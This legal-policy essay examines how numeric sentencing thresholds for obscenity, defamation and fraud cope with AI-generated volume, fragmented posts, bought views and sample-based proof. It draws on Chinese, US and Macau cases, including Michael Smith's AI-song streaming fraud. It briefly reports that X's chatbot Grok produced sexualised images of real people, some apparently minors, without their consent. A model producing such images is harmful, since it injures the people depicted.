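With a cloud drive, a person can copy a folder of several thousand films from one account to another in seconds and then sell the password. Shine's *17 to face trial for spreading porn online* describes a man named Xie, whom police accused of making 50,000 yuan from accounts that held more than 4,200 videos. The number of videos was eight times the top-tier threshold, but the money only just reached the middle tier. Under the 2004 thresholds, one video corresponds to 500 yuan, about 42 times the 12 yuan that Xie allegedly earned per video. The ratio was almost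 the same in Wucheng a decade later. Xinhua's *China targets pornography on cloud storage* (2016) reported that the authorities were starting a campaign against this trade and had published six cases of people selling account details.

In 2017 the top court and the procuratorate issued a reply to lower courts on cases involving cloud drives (Supreme People's Procuratorate, 2018). Under the reply, courts still use the existing counts to decide whether someone has committed the offence. When deciding the punishment, they should not look at quantity alone, because of the nature of cloud drives. They must also weigh how far the material spread, the illegal income, the offender's past conduct, and whether children appeared in the material or received it.

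This approach responds to saturation by keeping the number as a threshold for the offence, where 200 images works about as well as any other figure, but no longer using it to fix the sentence. The drawback is losing the predictability that made the tiers attractive. A seller with 4,200 videos could read the 2004 tiers and know the likely range, but nobody can look up a sentence that depends on five unweighted factors.

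The reply covers cloud drives and doesn't mention AI, but its reasoning readily applies, because easy generation now inflates the count in the same way that easy copying did in 2017. A discount is somewhat harder to defend for generation, particularly when the pictures show real people, because a generator creates new material instead of copying a film that already exists.

### How large a discount?

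Zhu Zhanglin, the judge who handled the Yuyao case, proposed an approach close to the 2017 reply. Zhu told the Legal Daily that courts should consider how far the material spread, the risk of it spreading further and the harm it did. They should distinguish bulk generation from generation on demand, and public distribution from closed exchanges between a user and a system. Zhu would severely punish huge output that was widely distributed, but would reduce the count where the technology had inflated it. 千龙网's *越狱”AI大模型造黄，研发人员获刑冤不冤？* (2026), a commentary first published in Beijing Youth Daily, also argues that courts can no longer apply the old standards mechanically, because the technology inflates the numbers.

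Both of Zhu's distinctions have some basis. A user who asks for an image usually sees it, so 370,000 images made on demand at least correspond to 370,000 requests. A person who leaves a program running overnight may have 5,000 files that nobody has opened. But an image made for one customer has perhaps one viewer, while a pack that a seller makes in bulk and posts to a fan group may have hundreds.

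The two distinctions can conflict, and it is not obvious how a court should combine them. Wucheng involved bulk production for sale to groups, which Zhu's approach would treat as more serious than Yuyao's closed, on-demand generation. Yet only the Yuyao defendants went to prison. Income and teamwork explain that result much better than the manner of generation does.

Zhu gave no figure for the reduction, and its size can determine which tier applies. If a court counts one image in ten, Yuyao's total falls to about 26,600 and stays in the top tier. At one in a hundred, it is about 2,660, in the middle tier. At one in two thousand, it is 133, too few for an offence by image count. A court could justify any of these discounts as reasonable. Until the top court chooses one, measuring by income is at least a method that another court can repeat.

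Courts are unlikely to get a general instruction to be lenient. According to the same commentary, the top court's September 2026 opinion on AI disputes called for firm punishment of people who use deepfakes (AI-made images or recordings that imitate real people) to make or spread obscene material.

### An American count that was already full

Even without generative AI, broadband and cheap storage pushed most offenders past the top image threshold in the US sentencing guideline for possessing or trading child abuse images. In a 2021 report on these offences, the US Sentencing Commission found that the median case in fiscal year 2019 involved 4,265 images, about seven times the 600 that bring the maximum increase of five levels. About 77 per cent of offenders received that maximum.

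An increase that applies to three-quarters of offenders mostly raises the starting point for sentencing and does little to distinguish more serious offenders from less serious ones. The Second Circuit made this criticism in *United States v. Dorvee* (2010), observing that several of the guideline's increases apply in nearly all cases and leave little difference between the recommended sentences for ordinary offenders and the most dangerous ones.

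American judges can calculate the recommended range and then depart from it, because the guideline is only advisory. In the Commission's 2019 data, 30 per cent of these offenders received a sentence within the range, and most of the rest received less. Chinese judges lack this option, and their courts seem to have got around the count by turning to another counted unit. The American approach is more open, since the calculated range and the actual sentence both appear on the record, but it makes the sentence depend heavily on which judge hears the case.

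The Commission recommended shifting the emphasis from quantity to the content of a collection, the offender's involvement with others who trade such material, and any history of abusing children. It cannot easily make the change alone, because Congress wrote the sentencing increases based on image counts.

The guideline's commentary counts a computer-generated image as one image, just like a photograph, so the guideline already covers AI-made images. Constitutional law, however, treats the two differently. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on images that only appear to show children, partly because making them harms no actual child. Congress responded in 2003 with a law against obscene depictions of minors that doesn't require prosecutors to prove the minor exists.

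The 2003 law gives a defence to someone who possessed fewer than three such images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police. The drafters probably had in mind a person who comes across a picture or two by accident. Image generators commonly return several pictures for one request, so a single use can exceed the limit.

Prosecutors used the 2003 law against Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin man whom they charged in May 2024 with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images of minors and with sending such material to a 15-year-old boy. They alleged that Anderegg had made thousands of images with Stable Diffusion, a freely available image generator. In February 2025 the trial judge dismissed the possession charge, relying on *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), which protects the private possession of obscene material at home, but left the other charges in place. The government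 appealed.

The number of images had no bearing on that ruling, because a person has the same protection under *Stanley* with 10,000 obscene pictures as with ten. But if Anderegg were convicted on the remaining charges, a count in the thousands would add the full five levels, the same as for a collector with 600 photographs of real children being abused. Treating these two alike is a worse error than the one the Chinese courts were trying to avoid, because here the count also doesn't show whether anyone was hurt in making the images.

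The case looks quite different when AI images show real children. In 2023 a federal court in North Carolina sentenced David Tatum, a child psychiatrist, to 40 years in prison. He had secretly recorded a minor and used AI to turn ordinary photographs of clothed girls into abuse images. Few people would want to count those images for less because software made them quickly.

### Where volume still matters

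Quantity is still relevant because large numbers of files burden people other than the offender, and some of those burdens grow with every additional file.

Larger counts mean more work for investigators. One person would need more than a thousand hours, or about 26 working weeks, to look at all 370,000 Yuyao stills for ten seconds each. In child abuse cases, officers also have to consider whether each realistic image shows a real child who needs rescuing, and ruling out fakes takes time from the search for real victims. Someone who produces 100,000 convincing fakes therefore does more of this harm than someone who produces 100, even if both used a single command.

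Mass generation can also flood an online space. A few obscene pictures are a nuisance that moderators can remove, but thousands a day can overwhelm the moderators or drive people out. This damage depends on how many pictures reach the public, so it is a reason to count the pictures people publish, but not those they only store.

The strongest argument for considering volume concerns the people in the pictures. The University of Passau's *Who bears responsibility for AI-generated child pornography?* describes how users of the social network X flooded it for weeks with revealing images made by its built-in chatbot, Grok. The chatbot had made the images from public photographs without the subjects' consent, and some showed minors. The university's researchers concluded that German law allows the prosecution of technology companies that tolerate such abuse.

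The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated in January 2026 that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Like the Yuyao examiners, the group worked from a sample, in this case 20,000 images. "Sexualised" is a much wider category than "obscene" or "child pornography" and includes pictures of people in underwear, so far fewer images would meet those legal definitions.

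Even so, the estimate suggests that the old tiers would be of little use in sentencing the provider of such a service. Three million images in eleven days is about 190 a minute. If a court held the provider responsible for every one, as the Yuyao court did, and only one image in a hundred met the Chinese definition of obscene, the output would still pass the top-tier line of 5,000 in less than two days. It would add another 5,000 about every two days after that, with no effect on the sentence.

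A count of images also doesn't measure how many people were harmed. A thousand pictures of one woman count the same as one picture each of a thousand women. For images of real people, the number of victims would be a better unit than the number of files, because making another version of a picture adds no new victim. But someone still has to identify the victims, which is slow and may well be impossible when the photographs come from strangers' accounts.

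## What happens when harm is spread across many small pieces?

In the Chinese obscenity cases, software pushed almost every defendant past the highest threshold. Software can also produce an enormous total in which no single item comes near a threshold. Fragmentation is the division of one harmful activity into pieces that each stay below a threshold. Some people do it deliberately, as the gambler Waldemar Ratzlaf did with his cashier's cheques. It can also happen without a plan, because a text generator rarely writes the same paragraph twice.

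### 400,000 views of a thousand posts

Suppose someone has a program write 1,000 false posts about a schoolteacher, each worded differently and each viewed 400 times. Together the posts get 400,000 views, 80 times the Chinese defamation threshold of 5,000, but each post reaches only 8 per cent of the threshold.

Whether many small posts reach the threshold depends on which views the court adds together. The rule counts views of "the same" defamatory information, which could mean the same text or the same accusation. A court could also use the yearly total for one author.

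| What the court adds together | Views | Compared with 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One text | 400 | 8% |
| One accusation, if all the posts make the same one | 400,000 | 80 times |
| One author's posts in a year, if one person wrote them all | 400,000 | 80 times |
| One author's posts in a year, if 100 people wrote ten each | 4,000 | 80% |
| Everything the public saw about the teacher | 400,000 | 80 times |

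Adding up views by accusation works if all 1,000 posts claim that the teacher stole school funds. But a program can vary the accusation as easily as the wording. If it invents 100 different accusations and writes ten posts about each, every accusation gets 4,000 views and falls short of the threshold. The court also has to decide when two accusations are the same, so it can no longer rely on view counts alone.

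The author's yearly total avoids that difficulty. Thirteen posts would be enough (13 × 400 = 5,200), however much they differed. The teacher has to prove that one person was responsible for at least 13 of them and knew they were false.

No Chinese threshold uses the total that the public saw about a victim. That total is the closest of the five to what defamation law protects, since the teacher's reputation suffers from all 1,000 posts together. But using it would make a person who wrote one post answer for 999 others. The interpretation partly fills this gap by treating a case as serious at any count if it has a grave consequence, such as the victim's mental breakdown. Someone must then connect the breakdown to particular posts. Wang and Wu (2025), legal scholars writing on online defamation, treat the spread of a post by other people as an intervening factor between the author's act and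 the harm. With a thousand posts and one breakdown, a court would have to weigh how much each author contributed to the harm.

Replacing a numeric threshold with a general standard doesn't remove the problem. The English test of serious harm applies to the publication of "a statement", and a statement with 400 readers may not meet it.

### How much automated accounts produce

A thousand posts is a small number for current software. Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025), writing for AI Forensics, a non-profit that investigates online platforms, studied 354 TikTok accounts that post AI-generated videos with little human involvement. The accounts had published 43,798 posts and drawn more than 4.5 billion views. They added 9,898 of those posts between 13 August and 13 September 2025, and one account published 70 in a day.

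Most of these videos do not defame anyone. They show cartoon toddlers, talking animals, sexualised women and, in some cases, invented news. The researchers found the accounts by training a new TikTok profile to receive AI videos, so the sample leans towards material TikTok was already recommending. It is a poor guide to the average automated account, but it shows how views spread over a large output.

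The 43,798 posts drew 4.5 billion views, an average of about 103,000 each, or some 20 times the Chinese defamation threshold. Hardly any account averaged close to that. Of the ten accounts that posted most during the month, five averaged fewer than 2,500 views a post. One of the five published 186 videos that averaged 2,442 views, or roughly 454,000 in all, and only six of the videos passed 10,000. Its total views, and the way they were spread across its videos, are close to those in the schoolteacher example.

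A few very popular videos account for most of the rest. None of the ten most active accounts was among the ten most viewed, and the correlation between posting and views was only 0.20, so differences in posting explain about 4 per cent of the differences in views. An operator who can't predict which video will succeed has a reason to publish many. Video generators make that affordable. At the prices Stanusch and colleagues collected, an eight-second clip from one of Google's cheaper models cost $1.20.

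A per-item threshold catches an operator mainly when an occasional post goes viral. If 99 posts get 400 views each and one gets a million, the average is 10,396 views, but the rule applies to each post separately. An operator who spreads a million views evenly over 1,000 posts has only 1,000 views on each.

Stanusch and colleagues also found that most of the content on the ten most-viewed accounts came from the same prompt (the written instruction to the AI model) or a slightly edited one. This suggests another way to define "the same" item, by treating everything made from one prompt as one piece of information. That would fit the schoolteacher case well, but usually only the operator and the AI company have the prompt.

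Platforms' own rules have a similar gap. In *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined the published policies of 40 social media platforms and found that most focus on AI content that breaks existing rules or lacks a label. A moderator who checks posts one at a time against such rules can approve a thousand near-copies without noticing that they form a campaign.

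### Seventy-two videos

In *第 309/2023號（刑事上訴案）*, Macau's Court of Second Instance (2024) had to decide whether someone who posted 72 social media videos making false claims about one person had committed 72 offences or one "continuing offence". That category covers repeated, similar acts where outside circumstances made it easier to offend again and so reduced the offender's blame.

The court counted 72, reasoning that the defendant had conceived and created each video afresh rather than simply repeating the same content. It also did not treat the mere existence of social media platforms as reducing the defendant's blame.

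The variety of the texts therefore counted against the defendant in Macau, where defamation needs no minimum number of views. Under the mainland rule, it would help the defendant if the court counted each text separately. Neither result depends much on how many people believed the lies.

The Macau court's reasoning also depends on creative effort. If a person types one command and a program writes, voices and uploads 72 different videos, it is hard to say that the person conceived each one afresh. A defence lawyer could argue that there was one decision and so one offence. The prosecution could reply that the victim suffered 72 publications either way. This seems the better argument, but it rests on harm rather than the effort that the court emphasised.

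### One person with many accounts, and many people with one

Spreading posts over several accounts avoids a numeric threshold only if nobody can show who controls the accounts. Stanusch and colleagues found one operator who posted invented news under three account names, and another whose disaster videos vanished and then reappeared under a new name. Under the US law on deceptive email, prosecutors may add together the messages from all of a sender's accounts. China's yearly total has the same effect for defamation. Both rules depend on tracing the accounts to a known person.

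Gathering proof is often the hardest step for a private victim. Chinese guiding opinions of September 2023 on online abuse acknowledge that victims often don't know their attackers and struggle to identify them and collect evidence. Since 2015, Article 246 of China's Criminal Law has let a court ask the police to help a victim who can't obtain the proof alone. This helps if records survive, but accounts can become inaccessible. Of the 383 TikTok accounts that AI Forensics first identified in the summer of 2025, 68 were inaccessible by mid-November, and the researchers could not tell for certain whether TikTok or the owners had taken them down.

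Harm can also come from thousands of accounts that belong to different people. In 2012 many Twitter users passed on a false accusation linking Lord McAlpine, a British politician, to child abuse. Hogan Lovells' *Global defamation and social media* mentions reports that he was pursuing at least 10,000 of them. English law allowed this because it defines a publisher broadly enough to include someone who repeats another person's statement, but suing 10,000 people over one tweet each would be difficult in practice. McAlpine eventually set his own numeric threshold, dropping his claims against users with fewer than 500 followers and asking them to give to charity instead.

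The Chinese rule would handle reposts more simply, by attributing them all to the author of the original falsehood, so 10,000 reposts would put that author at 20 times the threshold of 500. But if 10,000 people each write their own version, the court has no original author to hold responsible for the total, and none of the aggregation doctrines combines the acts of strangers with no common plan.

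Chinese officials call this problem *fa bu ze zhong*, "the law doesn't punish a crowd." At the Supreme People's Court's briefing on the 2023 opinions, they conceded that this happens in online abuse cases because responsibility is hard to divide among so many participants. In *网络暴力犯罪处罚范围的教义学建构*, Li Bencan (2025), a law professor at Wuhan University, adds that much of what a crowd writes is emotional and only weakly unlawful, or not unlawful at all.

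Li considers whether to borrow the idea of an accumulation offence, which criminalises acts that do almost no harm singly but would do great harm if everyone did them, such as tipping a bucket of waste into a river. A court can punish someone for tipping one bucket without showing that it killed any fish. Li accepts such offences only to protect major collective interests, such as human survival or a working economy. Online abuse mostly injures particular people, so Li rejects the analogy. That seems right, because punishing one rude comment for the harm a million might do would criminalise a great deal of ordinary speech.

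Li proposes instead that prosecutors concentrate on people who start, organise or incite an attack, and treat their use of the internet for the offence as serious enough in itself, without also applying a numeric threshold. For ordinary participants, Li would add up each person's own small acts, as courts add up the sums in a series of thefts. In the schoolteacher example, the organiser of 100 volunteers would be guilty and a volunteer with ten posts would probably not be. The proposal works when a crowd has an organiser, but there would be no organiser to prosecute if a hundred strangers each asked a chatbot for a few nasty stories about the same teacher.

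### An audience of one

A program can also write a separate message for each reader. In ordinary defamation law, even an email to one person can be defamatory, as Leung (2021) explains in *Defamation issues*, a chapter for community lawyers in Australia. Most Australian states have since added a requirement of serious harm, so the size of the audience now matters more, though one reader might still be enough if that reader is the victim's employer.

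If a program sends 6,000 parents a different private message about the schoolteacher, each message gets at most one view, and the case passes 5,000 views only when the sender's messages are totaled over the year. Fraud law in China handles this better because it counts messages sent, so 5,000 fraudulent messages meet the threshold even if each one is different. In the US, fixed damages of $500 for each unlawful automated call give every recipient a reason to sue, and no total is needed.

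These rules are harder to apply when each reader receives a statement in a separate chatbot conversation. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit and received a false statement that Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for the company, partly because the journalist, the only known reader, had not believed the statement. The judge considered one conversation because the evidence covered only one. If a chatbot gave the same false answer to 50,000 people, the victim would probably never learn of most of them, and no public page would show a count.

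The case of AlienChat, a Shanghai companion app, raises this problem in criminal law. A court can reasonably treat each private chat on the app as a small harm, but it has much less reason to ignore how many there were.

### Michael Smith's songs

The best-documented case of deliberately spreading harm involves music. *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), a U.S. Department of Justice indictment filed in New York, describes how a North Carolina musician took money from streaming services between 2017 and 2024. The services pool a share of their revenue and divide it among songwriters, performers and labels according to how often listeners play each song. One play often earns less than a cent. Smith opened accounts in false names, had automated programs play songs he owned, and collected the royalties.

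In October 2017 he emailed himself the arithmetic. He had 52 cloud computing accounts, each running 20 false listeners, and each listener could play about 636 songs a day:

52 × 20 × 636 = 661,440 plays a day

661,440 × $0.005 = $3,307.20 a day, or about $1.2 million a year

Smith owned too few songs to hide that many plays. If he had directed them at 100 songs, each would have received about 6,600 a day from unknown listeners, and the services would have noticed. Spread over 100,000 songs, the same plays come to fewer than seven a day each. "If we get too many streams on one song it comes down," he wrote to a partner in May 2019.

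From 2018 the head of an AI music company sent Smith the AI-generated songs he needed, thousands a week, eventually supplying hundreds of thousands. Smith gave them invented titles and artists. By February 2024 he had claimed more than four billion plays and $12 million in royalties since 2019, or about 0.3 cents a play. If he used 200,000 songs, each had about 20,000 plays over five years, or roughly 11 a day. WSOC-TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026) reports 80.9 million plays in one month of 2023.

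Smith divided the plays among many songs to avoid the streaming services' fraud detection, which looks for unusual activity on individual tracks. No statute limits the number of plays per song. Prosecutors charged him with conspiracy to commit wire fraud, based on the lies he told and the total he took, which they put at more than $10 million. Dividing the plays among more songs did not reduce that total.

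Smith's splitting may even have strengthened the case against him. A prosecutor usually has to show that small takings belong to one scheme before adding them up, and Smith had explained the scheme in his emails. Splitting a deposit to evade a report is itself an offence in banking law, whereas Smith's splitting was evidence of a different offence.

It also did not hide him completely. A distributor told him in March 2018 that one of his songs showed signs of abuse, and by October the distributor was planning to remove his music. He denied everything and continued for years.

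According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026), Smith pleaded guilty on 19 March 2026 and was sentenced on 6 October. Help Net Security's *Fake AI songs streamed billions of times, netting fraudster $10 million* reports that he agreed to forfeit $8,091,843.64 and that the charge carries a maximum sentence of five years. Cooke's *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (2026) reports that prosecutors had wanted close to four years and that the judge stressed how long the fraud had lasted.

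Smith's lawyers argued that the scheme hadn't really affected any artist. Prosecutors and music industry groups disputed this, and the way the pool works shows what each side had in mind. Say the pool is R dollars, real listeners play songs G times and false listeners play them F times. An artist with a real plays should receive R × a/G but actually receives R × a/(G + F). Everyone therefore loses the same fraction:

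fraction lost = F / (G + F)

If one play in 1,000 is false, an artist who should have earned $3,000 in a year loses $3. No artist would notice that, let alone sue. The lawyers were right about any one artist, but the losses added up to more than $8 million.

A fraud prosecution doesn't depend on a complaint from any of them, which is why prosecutors could pursue Smith. Cooke describes his conviction as the first in the US for streaming fraud, although such fraud is common. IBTimes UK's *First Music Streaming Fraud Case* reports that the French service Deezer was receiving up to 60,000 AI-generated songs a day and flagged about 85 per cent of their plays as fraudulent.

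Defamation law is much weaker here, because in China the victim normally has to bring the case. If a program writes one false post about each of 1,000 people, and each post has 400 readers, the victims may all decide that going to court isn't worthwhile. The 2013 interpretation lets the authorities prosecute someone who defames many people and has a bad effect on society. But it doesn't define how many people or how bad an effect, so a general standard replaces the numeric threshold in the cases where victims are least likely to act.

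### Twenty households and an electrician

Sometimes thousands of people each do a little harm with the help of one provider. Yan Erpeng (2020), the Hainan University professor who later criticised the AlienChat convictions, discusses this in *网络共犯中的罪量要素适用困境与教义学应对*. In one of Yan's examples, an electrician named Li altered the meters of 20 households during 2000 so that they ran slow, and took a reward each time. Together the households stole 18,000 yuan of electricity, an average of 900 each, and each stayed below the threshold for theft.

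Under the traditional Chinese doctrine of joint crime, Li should go free, because an accomplice must help with a crime and none of the households committed one. Online services face the same question on a larger scale, because a single host or payment company may serve thousands of small offenders.

Since 2010 the Chinese court and procuratorate have dealt with this by setting separate thresholds for helpers. Under the 2011 rules on computer crime, someone who knowingly provides hosting, payment or similar services to hackers can be guilty after earning 5,000 yuan from those services. For gambling and obscene sites, the thresholds for helpers include the number of sites served and the fees received. Prosecutors don't have to show that any particular customer met the threshold for the customer's own offense.

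Yan supports the result and tries to find a principle for it. On Yan's account, a person can be an accomplice as long as the other person did the type of act the law describes, such as taking electricity without paying. A court should then decide separately for each participant whether the amount was large enough. Under this approach, each household's share is too small, but the electrician is responsible for all 18,000 yuan.

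One objection is that quantity is part of what makes an act criminal in Chinese law, so convicting the electrician would turn twenty acts that are not crimes into a crime by someone who committed none of them. Yan replies that a theft below the threshold is still unlawful, and the police can punish it as a minor offence, so the electrician was helping with wrongdoing.

That reply limits how far the idea can apply to AI services. If customers use an image generator to make and sell obscene pictures, with each customer staying below 200, the provider could be held responsible for the total on Yan's reasoning. If customers only chat with the machine in private, it is doubtful that they commit the prohibited type of act, so the provider may not have assisted any such act. This would explain why the same scholar could defend adding up the households' electricity and still doubt the AlienChat verdict.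 The Shanghai and Yuyao courts avoided the difficulty by treating the developers as producers.

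## Who controls the count, and how is it proved?

Relying on the totals in these cases means assuming that the count is correct and that the defendant should answer for it. Chinese internet users challenged the second assumption as soon as the defamation interpretation appeared in September 2013. The author of a post decides what it says, but other people, possibly including the author's enemies, decide whether it gets 500 reposts.

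### Five hundred reposts from an enemy

Hu Yihua, a Beijing lawyer, joked on Weibo about using "zombie followers" (fake accounts run by software) to repost anything bad written about him until the writers went to prison, according to Business Insider's *If You Post A Rumor To The Internet And It Gets Reposted*. Another user, quoted in the South China Morning Post's *Up to three years in prison for Chinese internet users*, thought the easiest way to jail an enemy would be to forward his untrue post 500 times. SiliconANGLE's *China Threatens To Jail Anyone Guilty Of Spreading “Online Rumors”* (2013) pointed out that reposts were easy to buy.

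Fake views were also cheap. According to Sixth Tone's *After E-Commerce, Fake Clicks Contaminate Video Platforms*, a few yuan bought thousands of views from programmers whose scripts imitated real users. In a 2019 case before the Beijing Internet Court, a seller of fake web traffic sued a customer for 30,743 yuan, the price of about 27.9 million visits. At that rate, 5,000 visits cost 5.50 yuan. Reposts cost more because each needs an account. In 2020, researchers at the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Latvia spent €300 on fake engagement and received 323,202 views and 3,726 shares, along with likes and comments. The shares alone were more than seven times the Chinese threshold for reposts.

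Officials' main reply to critics is that an honest mistake is not a crime. That only partly answers this objection, because it does not protect someone who deliberately lied to 40 readers, normally too few for a crime, and then found 500 fake accounts repeating the lie.

Some people who buy reposts could themselves be guilty of defamation under the interpretation. The text that Huanqiu printed covers anyone who spreads a damaging story knowing it is invented, if the circumstances are bad enough. This would not apply to Hu, who would be spreading lies about himself. Another article of the Criminal Law punishes people who invent facts to get someone prosecuted, and a victim who bought reposts and showed them to the police as genuine would arguably be doing that.

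### "Actually" viewed

A better reply is that the rule counts the times a post was "actually" clicked or viewed, which gives a court a reason to leave out false clicks. But the article that sets the thresholds puts "actually" before clicks and views and not before reposts, while the article on yearly totals puts it before all three. Read literally, the rule would exclude fake reposts when a court adds up a year's posts but not when it judges a single post, which the drafters can hardly have intended.

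Wang and Wu propose a more detailed rule. They would subtract views by the victim and by robots, because these do no real damage to the victim's reputation, but keep views by the website's own staff. They would count reposts by robots, probably because a robot's repost can put the lie in front of human readers. But 500 zombie accounts may have no human followers, in which case nobody new has seen the post. Subtracting robot reposts as well seems fairer, since any people those reposts reached should be counted among the views.

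Wang and Wu's account of causation offers some protection here. They treat other people's reposts as an intervening factor and ask whether the reposting was abnormal, considering whether the author could have foreseen it, how closely it was connected with the original post, and whether it was itself legitimate. Ordinary reposting easily counts as normal, since people who publish a scandalous story expect others to share it. Reposts that an enemy bought to have the author jailed would probably fail on legitimacy and perhaps on foreseeability.

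The objection about ordinary strangers is harder to answer, because their reposts are a normal result of posting. Li Bencan asks whether holding the person who starts an online attack responsible for all of it breaches the principle that people answer only for their own guilt. Li's main answer is that starting, organising or inciting an attack directly causes what follows. Guo Zhilong (2024), in *刑法上恶劣影响情节的经验考察与理论构建*, takes a similar view on whether publicity in general should make a crime more serious. Guo accepts that media attention depends partly on chance, but would still have courts consider it and ask, among other things, whether the publicity was legitimate and respected media ethics. The law often lets luck affect punishment, as when a careless driver happens to hit someone. A bought count is different because the buyer chose the result.

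### How courts have treated fake views

Chinese courts have decided several civil cases about fake traffic. In the Beijing case, the court held that the contract for fake visits was void because it harmed the public interest, refused to make the customer pay, and confiscated the money involved. A Shanghai court ordered the company Feiyi to pay the video platform iQiyi 500,000 yuan for creating at least 950 million false views over four months in 2017, and an appeal court upheld the award.

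Both courts treated inflation as a wrong by the people who sold or bought it. Neither had to work out how many of a post's views were real, which a defamation case would require.

That step can be difficult because several intermediaries may separate the buyer from the fake accounts. China IP Magazine describes a civil case in Chongqing about a one-shareholder company that used six websites to take orders for clicks, views and reads on Tencent's services, then passed the orders on to others. Someone who traced a burst of fake reposts to such a business would still have to find out who had paid for them.

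In *论流量造假的行为类型与刑法治理*, Zhang Chi and Wang Hao sort faked traffic into four types, mainly by purpose. One type is meant to damage its target, and they would prosecute it as extortion or as harm to a business's reputation, depending on the motive. Neither offence obviously fits someone who inflates the traffic on a private person's post to get its author convicted.

Statistics can help show that traffic was false. *A Statistical Analysis of WeChat Public Account's Abnormal PV* (2026) describes expert evidence in a civil dispute over an account on WeChat, China's main messaging app. The analysts compared page views at fixed points and over time, and found strong support for the claim that the traffic was abnormal. Shared internet addresses are another clue. Zhou Zhaocheng, who acted for the family of a teenager abused online, told Xinmin Weekly (2023) that some abuse was generated in batches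 to attract traffic and that many accounts often shared one address. However, an office or a mobile network can also put many real people behind one address.

### What a view measures

Even without fraud, view counts don't show how many people read a post. News reports of the Chinese rule often referred to 5,000 "users", but the rule is based on the number of times a post is viewed, so 2,000 people who look at it two or three times each can reach the threshold. Platforms also define views differently. X counts authors' views of their own posts and counts the same person again on a second device. YouTube traditionally required about 30 seconds of deliberate watching, but since March 2025 it has counted a view whenever one of its short videos starts or replays. The same short video could therefore have had 3,000 views under the old method and 8,000 under the new one, with the same audience.

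The Chinese interpretation does not define a view, so whoever designs a platform's counter partly decides who reaches 5,000. Bai Jing reads the yearly total as covering someone who posts defamatory material on several sites, such as Sina Weibo, Tencent Weibo and the Tianya forum. Adding views across sites makes the problem worse, because one site may count a brief appearance on a screen and another a deliberate click.

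Imperva, which sells bot protection, estimated that bots generated 51 per cent of web traffic in 2024, with malicious bots accounting for 37 per cent of all traffic. If the 51 per cent applied to a particular post, its counter would need to show about 10,200 views for 5,000 to be human. But the figure covers requests to all kinds of websites, and social platforms remove some bot views before displaying a total. The estimate is therefore a reason to check counts close to the threshold, but a poor basis for halving every count.

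Sun Yuan and Shi Da (2024), in *论网络型诽谤罪之诉讼证明*, put the burden of proving the elements of defamation on the accuser, although they would accept weaker proof from a private accuser than from a prosecutor. This burden matters because a defendant can easily suggest that the views came from robots, and the victim usually lacks the platform's logs that could settle the point.

A Hangzhou woman whom the press calls Xiaogu faced an earlier version of this difficulty in 2020, after two men made up a story that she had an affair with a courier. Much of the spread was in WeChat groups, which have no public view counter. According to Xinmin Weekly, she asked people online to send her screenshots of the story, and 198 did. Together the screenshots showed at least 60,000 reads. Some reads may have been counted more than once, but even a sixth of the total, 10,000, would be double the threshold. Prosecutors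 later took over the case, and in April 2021 a court gave each man a suspended one-year sentence.

The errors matter even less in a case Li Bencan discusses, in which a false story drew 470 million views and 75,608 comments. Even if 99.9 per cent of those views came from robots, the remaining 470,000 would be 94 times the threshold.

### Proof by sample

Xiaogu's problem was too little evidence, while investigators of AI services usually have too much. *网络犯罪数额证明难题及其应对*, a law article on proving amounts in online crime, separates these two problems and lists sampling among the official remedies. It warns that hasty remedies can weaken the legal rules they are meant to serve, and recommends improving methods of proof before relaxing what prosecutors must show.

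China's main rule on sampling is in a 2022 opinion on procedure in online crime cases. When there are too many similar items to collect one by one, investigators should select a proportion or a number of them and explain the selection. Prosecutors and judges must check that the method was scientific, and a court left with reasonable doubt must decide in the defendant's favour.

The Yuyao image case shows how well this can work. The estimate that 72 per cent of the stills were obscene came from a random sample of 12,500. If the examiners drew the images independently, the usual margin of error is

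1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 1.96 × √(0.72 × 0.28/12,500) ≈ 0.008

where p is the share found and n is the size of the sample. About 95 per cent of such samples give a share within 0.8 percentage points of the true one. For all 370,000 images, the range is about 263,000 to 269,000 obscene ones.

The formula accounts only for chance in which images were sampled. If other examiners had called 60 per cent of the images obscene, the estimate would fall to 222,000, a change many times larger than the sampling error. A larger sample would not reduce disagreement between examiners, but having two examiners judge the same images separately would measure it.

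### Twelve thousand chats, 150 people

The AlienChat sample was almost the same size, 12,495 chats, of which 29 per cent were obscene. The same formula again gives a margin of 0.8 points, but that is too small because the chats came from only 150 paying users, an average of 83 each. Someone who has one obscene chat with a character is likely to have more, so the eightieth chat from the same person adds much less information than the first chat from someone new.

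Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, the number by which such clustering multiplies the variance of an estimate:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of chats per user, and ρ measures how alike one user's chats are. ρ is 0 if they are no more alike than chats from different users, and 1 if each user's chats are either all obscene or all innocent. The margin of error grows with the square root of the design effect.

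| ρ | Design effect | Equivalent number of independent chats | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 12,495 | 0.8 points |
| 0.1 | 9.2 | About 1,350 | 2.4 points |
| 0.3 | 25.7 | About 490 | 4.0 points |
| 1 | 83.3 | 150 | 7.3 points |

Press reports do not give enough detail to calculate ρ. These figures also assume that each user had the same number of chats, and unequal numbers would normally widen the margins.

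The relevant sample size for the estimate of 580,000 obscene chats across all 24,000 paying users is 150. If the standard deviation of obscene chats per user equalled the average, the margin of error would be 16 per cent, giving a range of about 490,000 to 670,000. If a few heavy users made the standard deviation three times as large, the range would be roughly 300,000 to 860,000.

A simpler estimate avoids guessing about heavy users. Of the 150 people, 141 had at least one obscene chat. Allowing for sampling error, this implies that at least 89 per cent of all paying users, or about 21,000 people, had one too. Even at one chat each, the total would be about four times the top-tier line of 5,000.

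### When the error decides the sentence

Sampling error made no practical difference in either case, since both estimates were more than 50 times the top-tier line.

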